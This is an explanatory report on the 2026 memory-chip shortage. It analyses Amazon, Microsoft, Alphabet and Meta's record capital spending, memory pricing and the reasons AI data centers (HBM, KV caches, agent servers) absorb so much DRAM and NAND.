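# Hyperscaler capital spending and data centers' share of memory chips in the 2026 shortage

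## What was reported in May 2026, and what does a reader need to know first?

Memory chips, which hold the data and programs in phones, computers, cars and servers, ran short around the world in 2026. That year Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent company of Google) and Meta spent record sums on data centers, the buildings full of servers that run cloud services and artificial intelligence. The industry calls them hyperscalers because they run data centers on the largest scale. Their servers need a great deal of memory, and many news reports attributed the shortage to their spending.

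On May 1, just after the four companies had published their first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* put their combined plans for 2026 at $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. Alphabet and Meta had raised their forecasts, Microsoft had announced a budget far above what analysts expected, and Amazon had kept its plan to spend about $200 billion. The article also described data centers as consuming 70% of the world's memory output.

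Another claim was that AI demand had passed half of the market for DRAM and NAND flash, the two main types of memory chip. The likely source is *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) from Micron, an American memory maker. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors on March 18 that AI was driving data centers' share of DRAM and NAND demand above 50% in 2026, for the first time. His figure covers all data center demand, including servers not used for AI.

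These figures measure different things, so they can't be combined to calculate how much memory Amazon buys. The $200 billion is one company's budget. The 50% is a memory maker's forecast of demand, measured in bits of capacity. The 70% comes from the research firm TrendForce, which applied it in January to "high-end" memory chips, according to Mint's *The global memory-chip shortage will cost us all*.

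### What each type of memory does

DRAM is the memory that holds the data a processor is working on. It stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor and loses everything when the power goes off. In a phone or laptop, it holds open apps. A typical phone has 8 gigabytes of DRAM and a typical laptop has 16. A server's main processors use DRAM in the same way but need far more, which is supplied on plug-in boards called server memory modules, or RDIMMs.

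High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is DRAM in a different package. Manufacturers stack 12 to 16 layers of DRAM into a cube and place several cubes beside an AI processor, so data travels a very short distance and moves very fast (Sharma, 2026, *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*). One of Nvidia's Rubin processors carries up to 288 gigabytes of HBM, as much DRAM as 36 typical phones. Ordinary phones and PCs contain no HBM.

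NAND flash is slower and keeps its contents without power. It stores the photos and apps on a phone, and it is the memory in a PC's solid-state drive (SSD). Data centers use a version of that drive called the enterprise SSD. Micron sells one that stores 122 terabytes, about as much as 950 of Motorola's latest Edge phones, which have 128 gigabytes each.

Phones use a low-power kind of DRAM that Micron now also sells for servers, where it draws a third of the power of standard modules. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket*, reported on May 11 that Nvidia was moving to this kind of DRAM. That puts Nvidia in competition with phone makers for the same supply.

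### Who makes it, and how buyers and sellers set the price

Samsung and SK hynix, both South Korean, and Micron make nearly all the world's DRAM. *AI Has a Memory Problem* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the usual figure of "more than 90 percent". That was right in the third quarter of 2025, when the three companies took about 91% of DRAM revenue, according to TrendForce numbers in Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). By the second quarter of 2026 their share had fallen to 87.6%, while the Chinese maker CXMT had reached 9.5%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Their third-quarter shares in a Taiwanese news report, UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, add up to 87.1%. The three companies also make NAND flash, but they have more large competitors in that market.

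Most memory is sold at contract prices. A large buyer, such as a PC maker or a cloud company, agrees with a memory maker on a price for a set volume over a coming period, usually a quarter. The published contract price is an estimate. TrendForce's price service surveys manufacturers, distributors and buyers to work out a range, according to DRAMeXchange's *FAQ*. It leaves out special deals with strategic customers, so a hyperscaler may well pay a different price from the published one.

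The spot price is the price for immediate sale. Only about 5–10% of DRAM output reaches the spot market, where firms that assemble memory modules trade with brokers and distributors. The spot price normally rises above the contract price in a shortage and falls below it in a glut. On March 4, 2026, DRAM spot prices were above contract prices and traders were waiting for the second-quarter contract talks to begin, according to TrendForce's *[Insights] Memory Spot Price Update* (2026).

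In early January 2026, TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM (everything except HBM) to rise 55–60% in the first quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026). Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026) reported that the forecast had risen to 90–95% by February 2. American phone brands had largely settled their first-quarter contracts late in 2025, but Chinese phone makers were still finishing the previous quarter's. A single "first-quarter price" therefore averages deals that buyers struck months apart.

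Quarterly increases compound. A batch of DRAM that cost $100 in the third quarter of 2025 would have cost about $148 in the fourth, based on TrendForce's forecast of a 45–50% rise. The rise of roughly 95% in the first quarter of 2026 would bring it to about $288, and the projected 58–63% rise in the second quarter would bring it to about $460. Knight's *NAND contract prices surge over 600% since September 2025, DRAM up ~400%* cites Bloomberg's mid-May figure of a nearly 400% increase since September, which would put the same batch at almost $500.

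Quarterly bargaining became somewhat less important later in the year. TrendForce estimates that by the fourth quarter, long-term agreements (multi-year supply contracts) capped the price of nearly half of DRAM purchases.

### Bits, wafers and money

There are three common ways to measure the memory market. Bit shipments measure the memory capacity that customers receive. Wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips, measure the manufacturing capacity that a product uses. Revenue measures what customers pay. Data centers' share of memory is different under each measure.

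HBM is the main reason that measures in bits and in wafers differ. Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, told the Wall Street Journal that the company gives up three bits of conventional DRAM for each extra bit of HBM. HBM and DRAM also differ in price. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* cites a Counterpoint Research analyst who put DRAM at about $2 per gigabit in October 2026 and HBM4, the newest generation, as heading toward $4.

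A made-up DRAM industry that produces 100 bits shows the effect. Ten of the bits are HBM, 40 are server DRAM and 50 are everything else, which is close to the 2026 split that Joseph Wu of the Taiwanese DRAM maker Nanya described, as TrendForce reported. In this example, each HBM bit takes three times the wafer area of any other bit and sells for twice as much.

| Counted in | HBM | Server DRAM | All other DRAM | Data centers' share |
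|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | 10 | 40 | 50 | 50% |
| Wafer area | 30 | 40 | 50 | 58% |
| Money | 20 | 40 | 50 | 55% |

Estimates of data centers' share of memory chips depend as much on what they include as on the unit used. In December 2025, Taiwan's Commercial Times put AI's share of global DRAM supply at nearly 20% in equivalent wafers, as TrendForce (2025) noted. That estimate covered high-speed memory for cloud AI and excluded ordinary servers.

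When prices rise steeply, memory revenue grows much faster than the number of bits shipped. Gartner (2026) forecast in August that memory revenue would rise from $220 billion in 2025 to $837 billion in 2026, nearly four times as much, while Micron expected the industry's bit shipments to grow by only about a fifth. In the quarter Micron reported in March, revenue at its unit for phones and PCs rose 81% from the previous quarter, even though the unit shipped fewer bits.

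### What capital spending is

Capital spending, or capex, is money a company spends on things it will use for years, such as servers, buildings and power equipment. The company pays up front but deducts the cost from its profits gradually.

Suppose a company pays $60,000 in cash for a server at the start of 2026 and expects to use it for six years. Its capital spending for 2026 includes the full $60,000, but the server reduces its profit by only $10,000 a year from 2026 through 2031. Accountants call this yearly charge depreciation.

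Now suppose the memory in the same server costs $15,000 more. Capital spending rises to $75,000 and the yearly charge to $12,500, but the company still has one server. A larger budget can therefore mean more equipment, more expensive equipment or both. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed $25 billion of the company's budget to higher prices for memory chips and other components.

Memory makers' capital spending differs from hyperscalers' because it adds to the supply of memory, though only after a long delay. Micron expected to spend more than $25 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, much of it on factories, but it didn't expect the first wafers from its new Idaho plant until mid-2027.

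### Timeline, 2025 to December 2026

- **July–September 2025.** DRAM revenue rose 30.9% from the previous quarter to $41.4 billion, partly on higher contract prices.
- **October 2025.** SK hynix said that it had sold all its chips for 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).
- **October 29, 2025.** TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast increase in conventional DRAM contract prices for the fourth quarter from 8–13% to 18–23%.
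- **November 26, 2025.** TrendForce (2025) put the same increase at 45–50%.
- **December 2025.** Micron announced cuts to its consumer PC memory business. By the end of the month the Chinese phone makers Xiaomi and Realme had warned of higher prices.
- **February 2, 2026.** TrendForce's forecast for the first quarter reached 90–95%.
- **February 17, 2026.** Insurance Journal's *Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis* (2026) gave an estimate of $650 billion for the four hyperscalers' spending in 2026.
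- **March 18, 2026.** Micron forecast that data centers would account for more than half of DRAM and NAND demand in 2026, and announced its first five-year supply agreement.
- **April 30, 2026.** Samsung reported a record quarterly profit and said it expected the shortage to deepen in 2027, according to TechCentral's *Samsung sees no respite as memory shortage set to worsen* (2026).
- **May 1, 2026.** Tom's Hardware reported the $725 billion total and repeated the 70% figure.
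- **June 5, 2026.** Uko (2026), in *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*, reported that American trade groups had asked the government to respond to the shortage.
- **June 28, 2026.** Oreskovic (2026), in *Even Apple supply chain maestro Tim Cook couldn’t dodge the memory chip*, reported that Apple was raising Mac prices because of memory costs.
- **August 25, 2026.** TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory would make up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026.
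- **September 2026.** The contract price of a common DRAM chip, the 16-gigabit DDR5, reached $48. It had been $8.70 in October 2025.
- **Late November 2026.** SK hynix had sold out of DRAM and HBM through 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*.
- **November 27, 2026.** TrendForce said that DRAM buying had slowed slightly, and forecast that contract prices would level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, according to UDN's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫*.
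- **December 1, 2026.** TrendForce's figures, which Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) carried in English, put third-quarter DRAM revenue at more than $192 billion. TrendForce expected conventional DRAM contract prices to rise another 10–15% in the fourth quarter.

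## How much are the hyperscalers spending, and on what?

The $725 billion that Tom's Hardware reported on May 1 was the top of a range. In their late-April quarterly results, Alphabet and Meta each gave a low and a high forecast for capital spending. Added to the single figures from Amazon and Microsoft, these forecasts total $695 billion to $725 billion.

By the end of October, the forecast range for the four companies' spending was $720–740 billion. The 77% increase Tom's Hardware reported implies that they spent about $410 billion in 2025, so the October range would be an increase of 76–80%.

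### How the forecasts moved during 2026

Forecasts of capital spending for calendar 2026, in billions of dollars:

| Company | January/February | April/May | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| All four | about 630–660 | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

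Fitzgerald (2026) tallies the companies' results each quarter in *Follow the CAPEX* and gives the figures for January, July and October. The January figure of $140 billion for Microsoft is Fitzgerald's estimate, not a company forecast.

Statements from three of the companies confirm the April figures. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) gives a range of $180–190 billion, Meta (2026) announced $125–145 billion, and Microsoft (2026) told investors to expect roughly $190 billion. Shelf Awareness' *Amazon's First Quarter* (2026) reported that Amazon still intended to spend about $200 billion.

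The companies raised their forecasts for different reasons. Alphabet added $5 billion to both ends of its range in April to include investment related to Intersect, the data center and power plant developer it bought in March. Meta cited higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, data centers for later years. Amazon kept its forecast at $200 billion until July 30, when its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it to $220 billion because of memory costs, according to *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Gerut, 2026).

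Microsoft's capital spending forecast fell by $15 billion in July because of lease accounting, even though its plans hadn't changed. Accountants treat a lease that runs for most of an asset's useful life as a purchase and call it a finance lease. They treat a shorter one, an operating lease, more like rent. Of the two, Microsoft counts only finance leases as capital spending.

At the start of July, Microsoft raised the estimated life of its data centers from 15 years to 25, so some leases no longer count as capital spending. American accountants commonly count a lease as capital spending if it covers at least 75% of the building's life. A 15-year lease on a new building covers its whole life under the old estimate, but only 60% under the new one. Microsoft (2026) told investors on July 29 that its expectations for 2026 were otherwise unchanged.

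Without the change in lease accounting, the four companies' October forecasts would total about $735–755 billion, up $30–40 billion since April instead of the $15–25 billion shown in the table.

In October, Microsoft made a real cut of $5 billion to its annual forecast, which Fitzgerald attributes to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. In July, Microsoft had forecast capital spending of more than $50 billion for July through September. It spent $45.2 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. The shortfall is about as large as the cut to the annual forecast, so Microsoft seems to have postponed some spending into 2027 rather than scaled back its plans.

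### The third quarter, and why counts differ

By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 22% more than in the second quarter and 84% more than a year earlier. The total combines figures that don't all measure the same thing:

| Company | July–September 2026 | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | Purchases and finance leases |
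| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | Cash paid for property and equipment |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | Equipment received, plus the full value of new finance leases |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | Cash paid for property and equipment, plus repayments on finance leases |

Suppose Microsoft and Meta each sign a 15-year finance lease on a data center worth $1.5 billion. Microsoft adds the full $1.5 billion to its capital spending in the quarter when the lease begins. Meta adds only what it repays, an average of about $100 million a year. If the contract were an operating lease, neither company would add anything.

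Timing also affects the figures, because Microsoft counts equipment when it arrives, which may not be the quarter when it pays. From January through March it reported $31.9 billion of capital spending. Excluding $4.7 billion of finance leases, its purchases came to $27.2 billion, but it paid $30.9 billion in cash for property and equipment. In the third quarter its cash figure was $39.4 billion, lower than the reported one. Using that cash figure would reduce the four companies' total to about $204 billion.

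PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* has a higher total, $230.4 billion, because it includes the software and cloud company Oracle. It also reports much faster growth, with spending more than doubling from $105.8 billion a year earlier. Oracle can't be the main reason for the faster growth, because Fitzgerald's 84% implies that the other four companies alone spent about $114 billion a year earlier, more than PYMNTS counts for all five. PYMNTS took purchases of property and equipment from the companies' filings, so it probably left out most finance leases, which were a larger part of the total in 2025.

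Microsoft's and Oracle's fiscal years don't match the calendar year. Microsoft's runs from July through June, so it calls July–September 2026 the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Oracle's quarter ended in August. The annual forecasts in the table above all cover the calendar year.

The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, according to Fitzgerald. To meet their October forecasts they would need to spend another $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter, about as much as in the third or slightly more. The work is unevenly spread:

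- **Alphabet** has $63–73 billion left to spend, at least 23% more than in the third quarter.
- **Meta** has $49–59 billion left, at least 40% more.
- **Microsoft** has about $52 billion left, 15% more.
- **Amazon** has only about $43 billion left by Fitzgerald's count, little more than half of what it spent in the third quarter.

Amazon's forecast covers cash spending, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figures also include finance leases, which partly explains the difference. Even so, Amazon will probably have to slow its spending to stay within $220 billion.

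### Why some totals are much larger

In August, TrendForce's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) put the year's capital spending by nine companies at more than $886.7 billion. The nine are the four hyperscalers, Oracle, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The five American companies account for nearly 90% of the total, or a little under $800 billion. The Chinese companies account for roughly $90 billion, less than half of Amazon's budget. TrendForce's American total is broadly consistent with the companies' own forecasts if Oracle spends around $60 billion.

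The consultancy Deloitte expects hyperscalers to spend more than $1 trillion in 2026, a figure it attributes to its own analysis of announced plans. In a note, it gives the familiar $725 billion for the four largest, but it doesn't list the companies that would spend the remaining $275 billion or more. TrendForce's five additional companies would cover only a little over half of that. Deloitte also says its figure is more than double what the hyperscalers planned in January, but the four largest alone were planning around $640 billion then, so the total would have to be nearer $1.3 trillion. The companies' own forecasts are a better guide to 2026.

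Other estimates add up spending by project rather than by company. JPMorgan expects the world to spend $900 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Financial Express. Such an estimate can include data centers that smaller cloud firms or governments build, and it can leave out what hyperscalers buy for purposes other than AI.

### What the money buys

Alphabet gives the clearest breakdown. In the third quarter, the "vast majority" of its $51.4 billion in capital spending went to technical infrastructure. About 65% of the infrastructure money went to servers and networking equipment (at most $33 billion), and 35% went to data centers (at most $18 billion).

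Memory is in the first part, because it comes inside the servers. The buildings, with their power and cooling equipment, contain almost none.

The two parts also reduce profits at different speeds. Alphabet expects servers and networking equipment to last six years, and data centers to last between seven and 40. The $33 billion for servers and networking equipment reduces profit by $5.5 billion a year over six years, while the $18 billion for data centers, if spread over 20 years, reduces it by $0.9 billion a year. Servers therefore account for most of the depreciation, and Alphabet has to replace them several times during the life of a building.

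Alphabet's first- and third-quarter splits don't show whether servers are taking a growing share. In the first quarter, 60% went to servers alone, and the other 40% included networking equipment. The third-quarter figure for servers also included networking. If networking accounted for more than 5% of infrastructure spending that quarter, the share going to servers fell from the first quarter.

Microsoft's figures are similar. About two-thirds of its capital spending in each of the first two quarters of 2026 went to short-lived assets, mainly processors, and the share rose to about three-quarters in the third quarter. Higher memory and storage prices contributed to the increase, as AlphaSense noted. The new treatment of leases may have contributed too, because it removes some long-lived buildings from the total. Deloitte cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that servers make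 up about 60% of the $38 billion cost of a new one-gigawatt AI data center, or some $23 billion.

Amazon's budget is harder to interpret because the company does much more than run data centers. Its $200 billion plan covered AI, robots, semiconductors and satellites, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon also builds and equips warehouses for its stores.

Fitzgerald puts third-quarter capital spending at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, at $51.1 billion. That is 65% of the company's $78.7 billion total, although Fitzgerald gives the share as over 73%, perhaps because it leaves out finance leases. If AWS accounted for 65% to 73% of spending over the whole year, its part of the $220 billion would be roughly $140–160 billion. The $200 billion in the May reports therefore included spending on things other than data centers.

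### Purchase commitments and other people's buildings

At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its capital spending for 2026. It had another $152 billion of other obligations, mostly leases that hadn't started. These commitments total $1.08 trillion, and some extend beyond 2031, according to Alphabet's quarterly filing, as reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

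A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something later. Suppose a company agrees in 2026 to buy $10 billion of servers in each of the next three years. At the end of 2026 it has $30 billion of commitments, but the contract has added nothing to its capital spending. In 2027 the first $10 billion of servers arrive and are counted as capital spending, and the commitments fall to $20 billion. Adding the 2026 commitments to later years' capital spending would count the same servers twice.

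Not all of the $924 billion will become capital spending, because Alphabet's agreements cover inventory and energy as well as infrastructure. Electricity is a running cost, and the inventory includes parts for TPUs, Alphabet's own AI processors, which it has begun to sell to customers for their own data centers.

In August, *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) put Google's commitments at $811 billion, the largest of any company in the comparison. If that figure uses the same definition, Google's commitments grew by $113 billion within a quarter, more than twice what Alphabet spent on property and equipment in the same period.

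Hyperscalers also use data centers that other investors pay for. Meta owns 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, Fitzgerald notes. It will contribute about $8 billion and rent the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana one from 2029. The other $33 billion won't appear in Meta's capital spending during construction. The $720–740 billion total therefore understates how much is being built for the four companies, even though it includes Amazon's warehouses.

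### Where the cash comes from

For years the hyperscalers could pay for their data centers out of what their businesses earned, with plenty left over, but that changed in 2026. Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in cash in the third quarter and its capital spending was $51.4 billion, so its free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) was minus $9.1 billion. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that capital spending was 121% of operating cash flow.

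Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter, the first negative figure in its 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Besides data center spending, a $5.2 billion European fine dating from 2018 and a buildup of TPUs for sale lowered free cash flow in the third quarter, as IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* reported. Without the fine, third-quarter free cash flow would have been about minus $4 billion.

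Alphabet has plenty of money. It raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares during the quarter, and ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities.

Amazon's free cash flow fell from $1.2 billion in the twelve months to March to minus $7.6 billion in July's report, which probably also covers twelve months. Meta still had free cash flow of $12.4 billion in the first quarter, but by the third quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow, according to Fitzgerald. Microsoft, by contrast, had $19.6 billion in the second quarter and expects to stay positive through its fiscal year ending in June 2027. Its measure subtracts cash payments for property and equipment but not the value of new finance leases, which makes its position look somewhat better than its capital spending would suggest.

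The group's total free cash flow again depends on the period and the companies counted. Fitzgerald calculates that the four hyperscalers had $62 billion in the twelve months to September, 70% less than a year earlier. A Reuters analysis carried by Financial Express found that five companies, including Oracle, had a combined deficit of $14 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Unlike Fitzgerald's total, the Reuters figure for 2026 leaves out the last quarter of 2025, when spending was lower.

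The five companies cut their share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion, and Alphabet and Meta stopped theirs altogether. Meta also plans to raise $97.5 billion by selling new stock.

### What the companies have said about 2027

None of the four has given a figure for calendar 2027. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in April that capital spending would "significantly increase" and repeated the forecast in October. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026. Jassy said in July that Amazon would still be short of capacity in 2027, and AWS plans to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of that year. Microsoft has said only that its spending will grow in the fiscal year that ends in June 2027.

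Outside forecasts are more specific. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion together. TrendForce expects its nine companies to spend about $1.3 trillion, nearly 50% more than in 2026. The two forecasts are close, because the four hyperscalers would spend a little under $1.1 trillion if they kept their present share of TrendForce's total. However, about half of the fund managers in a November Bank of America survey expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months.

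The companies can adjust some of their spending. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in July that if demand weakened, the company could slow its purchases of processors, which have fairly short lead times and make up the largest part of its spending. It could also delay construction or fill new buildings with equipment in stages. Contracts for future purchases limit how much the companies can adjust, and Alphabet has committed to far more purchases than a single year's budget could cover.

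## Why do AI data centers need so much memory?

Nvidia sells much of its AI hardware by the rack, a cabinet of computers that work together as one machine. Its main model, the NVL72, has 72 AI processors and 36 CPUs, the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software and supply the AI processors with data. Both kinds of processor need DRAM, and the data center also needs NAND flash.

### Inside one rack

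Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors are usually said to have 192 gigabytes (GB) of HBM each, though Nvidia lists 372 GB for each pair in its GB200 rack, or 186 GB apiece. The next generation, Rubin, has up to 288 GB. Micron makes a 36 GB HBM cube for Rubin out of 12 layers of DRAM, and eight cubes make 288 GB. A full rack has 576 cubes, or 6,912 layers of DRAM.

The main processors have their own DRAM, the same low-power kind that phones use. Each one in Nvidia's Blackwell racks had up to 480 GB. Nvidia planned up to 1.5 terabytes (TB) for Vera, the main processor that goes with Rubin, but by June 2026 it had decided to halve that, according to TrendForce.

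The last two columns below show how many typical phones (8 GB of DRAM) or laptops (16 GB) would contain as much DRAM as one rack.

| NVL72 rack | HBM | Main processors' DRAM | Total | Phones | Laptops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 13.4 TB | 17 TB | 30 TB | 3,800 | 1,900 |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 20 TB | 17 TB | 37 TB | 4,600 | 2,300 |
| Vera Rubin, original plan | 20.7 TB | 54 TB | 75 TB | 9,300 | 4,700 |
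| Vera Rubin, after the cut | 20.7 TB | 28 TB | 49 TB | 6,100 | 3,000 |

The capacities come from Nvidia's specifications for the GB200, GB300 and Vera Rubin racks. The 28 TB in the last row is from TrendForce.

News reports often give a smaller figure. Dagens, a news site, equated the memory in a Blackwell rack with that of about a thousand smartphones. That works if you count only the rack's 13.4 TB of HBM and compare it with flagship phones. Micron says nearly 80% of the flagship phones that shipped in late 2025 had at least 12 GB.

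A large data center has hundreds of these racks. Nvidia's example of a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin processors and up to 42,000 TB of DRAM, as much as about 5 million typical phones. If the main processors had half as much memory, the site would still have as much DRAM as more than 3 million phones.

These totals exclude solid-state drives (SSDs). Data centers use SSDs to store models, training data and saved work, and Nvidia sells a separate storage rack to go with the NVL72. The amount of NAND flash per AI processor depends on what storage the buyer adds. TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* argues that SSDs are becoming more widely used because HBM is too expensive to use for everything and hard drives are too slow for real-time AI work.

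### Why running a model takes memory as well as training it

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters. Its developer trains it by running huge amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjusting the parameters. The processors have to access the parameters, the adjustments and many intermediate results quickly, so they need a lot of fast memory.

Running a finished model (inference) doesn't adjust its parameters, but they still have to be in memory. MiniMax M3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company MiniMax released in June 2026, has 428 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 856 GB, which requires the HBM of three Rubin processors.

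A model answers in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. TrendForce's *Memory Wall Bottleneck* (2026) describes prefill as limited mainly by computing power and decode as limited mainly by memory.

The reason is that decode does very little arithmetic with each byte it fetches. A processor's speed is limited by whichever of these is lower:

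- its peak rate of calculation
- its memory speed × the number of calculations it does per byte fetched

A Rubin processor can do 35,000 trillion calculations a second at 4-bit precision, and it can fetch 19.2 trillion bytes a second from its HBM. At that precision, one byte holds two parameters. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes four calculations per byte. When the processor serves a single conversation, it can therefore do at most 77 trillion calculations a second, about 0.2% of its peak, because it spends the rest of the time waiting for data.

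Serving many conversations together helps, because the processor can fetch a parameter once and use it for all of them. With 100 conversations, this simple calculation gives 22% of the peak instead of 0.2%. But each conversation needs its own working memory, so running the processors efficiently takes a lot more memory.

The gap between computing power and memory speed, which engineers call the memory wall, has grown over time. TrendForce cites research that found AI computing power tripling every two years while memory speed rose only 1.6 times over the same period. At those rates, six years would bring 27 times the computing power but only about four times the memory speed.

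### The key-value cache

Most of a conversation's working memory is its key-value cache. For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model writes a new token, it compares that token with the keys of the earlier ones to find which are relevant, then combines their values. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the system stores them in the cache.

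Without the cache, the model would have to process the entire conversation again for every new token. To write a 1,000-token answer about a 100,000-token document, the model processes about 101,000 tokens in total with a cache and about 100 million without one.

The size of the cache follows from a formula that appears in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026):

**Bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per value**

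The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Key-value heads are the separate sets of keys and values that a layer keeps, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. The total for several conversations of equal length is the result times the number of conversations.

M3's configuration, which MiniMax has published, gives 60 layers, four key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and two bytes per value. The cache for each token is therefore:

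2 × 60 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 122,880 bytes

That adds up quickly:

| Conversations with M3 | Cache |
|---|---|
| One, 100,000 tokens long | 12.3 GB |
| One at the model's maximum length, about 1 million tokens | 129 GB |
| 1,000 at once, each 100,000 tokens long | 12.3 TB |

A single conversation needs more memory than a typical phone has. The thousand conversations together need 14 times as much as the model's parameters. A Vera Rubin rack's HBM could hold the parameters and about 1,600 such conversations if it held nothing else.

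In 57 of its 60 layers, M3 uses sparse attention, which picks out the 16 most relevant blocks of 128 tokens and ignores the rest. This saves time, but the system still stores the keys and values for the whole conversation because the next token may need different blocks. It also keeps a separate index for finding the blocks, according to the developers of vLLM, a program for running models.

Operators can move a cache to cheaper memory when nobody is using it. If a user takes a break, the system can copy the 12.3 GB to an SSD and load it again later. Micron's 122 TB drive can hold about 9,900 caches of that size. Micron lists cache storage as one reason data centers are buying more NAND flash, along with databases for AI search and the replacement of hard drives. Nvidia has built a storage system for these caches into its Vera Rubin line, according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*.

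### Why AI agents need ordinary server memory too

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using other software. A coding agent might search a company's files, change a program, run the tests and try again when they fail. The model runs on AI processors, but the searches and tests run on main processors, which need their own DRAM.

This changes the mix of chips in a data center. Servers traditionally had one main processor for every eight AI processors. TrendForce says that new designs are moving toward one for every four or even fewer, and the NVL72 has one for every two. With 1 TB of DRAM per main processor, the effect for 72 AI processors would be:

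| Main processors to AI processors | Main processors | Their DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1:8 | 9 | 9 TB |
| 1:4 | 18 | 18 TB |
| 1:2 | 36 | 36 TB |

The NVL72 isn't good evidence of a recent change in the ratio, however, because the GB200 rack already had 36 main processors for 72 AI processors. Nvidia has instead increased the DRAM per main processor, from 480 GB to about 770 GB even after the cut.

Nvidia also sells racks that contain only main processors. One has 256 Vera chips and up to 400 TB of memory, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Taps Taiwanese Nanya Tech LPDDR5X Memory for Vera Rubin Platform*. That is as much DRAM as 50,000 typical phones have, and none of it is HBM.

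TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) forecasts that AI servers could overtake smartphones between 2028 and 2030 as the largest market for low-power DRAM, the kind of memory NVIDIA's Vera CPU uses.

Most other servers use standard memory modules, and demand for those has risen too. TrendForce says that in the second half of 2025, North American cloud companies began planning to buy much more standard server DRAM in 2026, as they expanded their general-purpose servers to run AI models. Micron attributes the strong demand for traditional servers partly to AI agents and partly to companies replacing old machines, but it doesn't say how much is due to each, so it's unclear how many of these servers the companies would have bought without AI.

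### Why HBM uses so much factory capacity

Micron gives up about three bits of ordinary DRAM for each extra bit of HBM it makes, partly because HBM's wiring takes up space that could otherwise store data. An ordinary DDR5 module sends data over 64 lines, while a cube of HBM4 has 2,048. Wires also run vertically through the silicon to connect the layers. As a result, an HBM chip is larger than an ordinary chip of the same capacity. Stacking alone doesn't explain the tradeoff, since 12 layers also store 12 chips' worth of data.

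Manufacturing losses are another cause, because one bad layer can ruin a whole cube. If each layer had a 99% chance of being stacked intact, 89% of 12-layer cubes would work, but only 85% of 16-layer cubes would.

TrendForce forecast early in 2026 that HBM would take 23% of DRAM wafers that year, up from 19% in 2025, as Dagens reported. A wafer of HBM yields only a third as much data capacity as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, so this shift reduces the total capacity a factory can produce from the same number of wafers.

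| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers used for HBM | 19 | 23 |
| Output of HBM | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Output of other DRAM | 81 | 77 |
| Total output | 87.3 | 84.7 |
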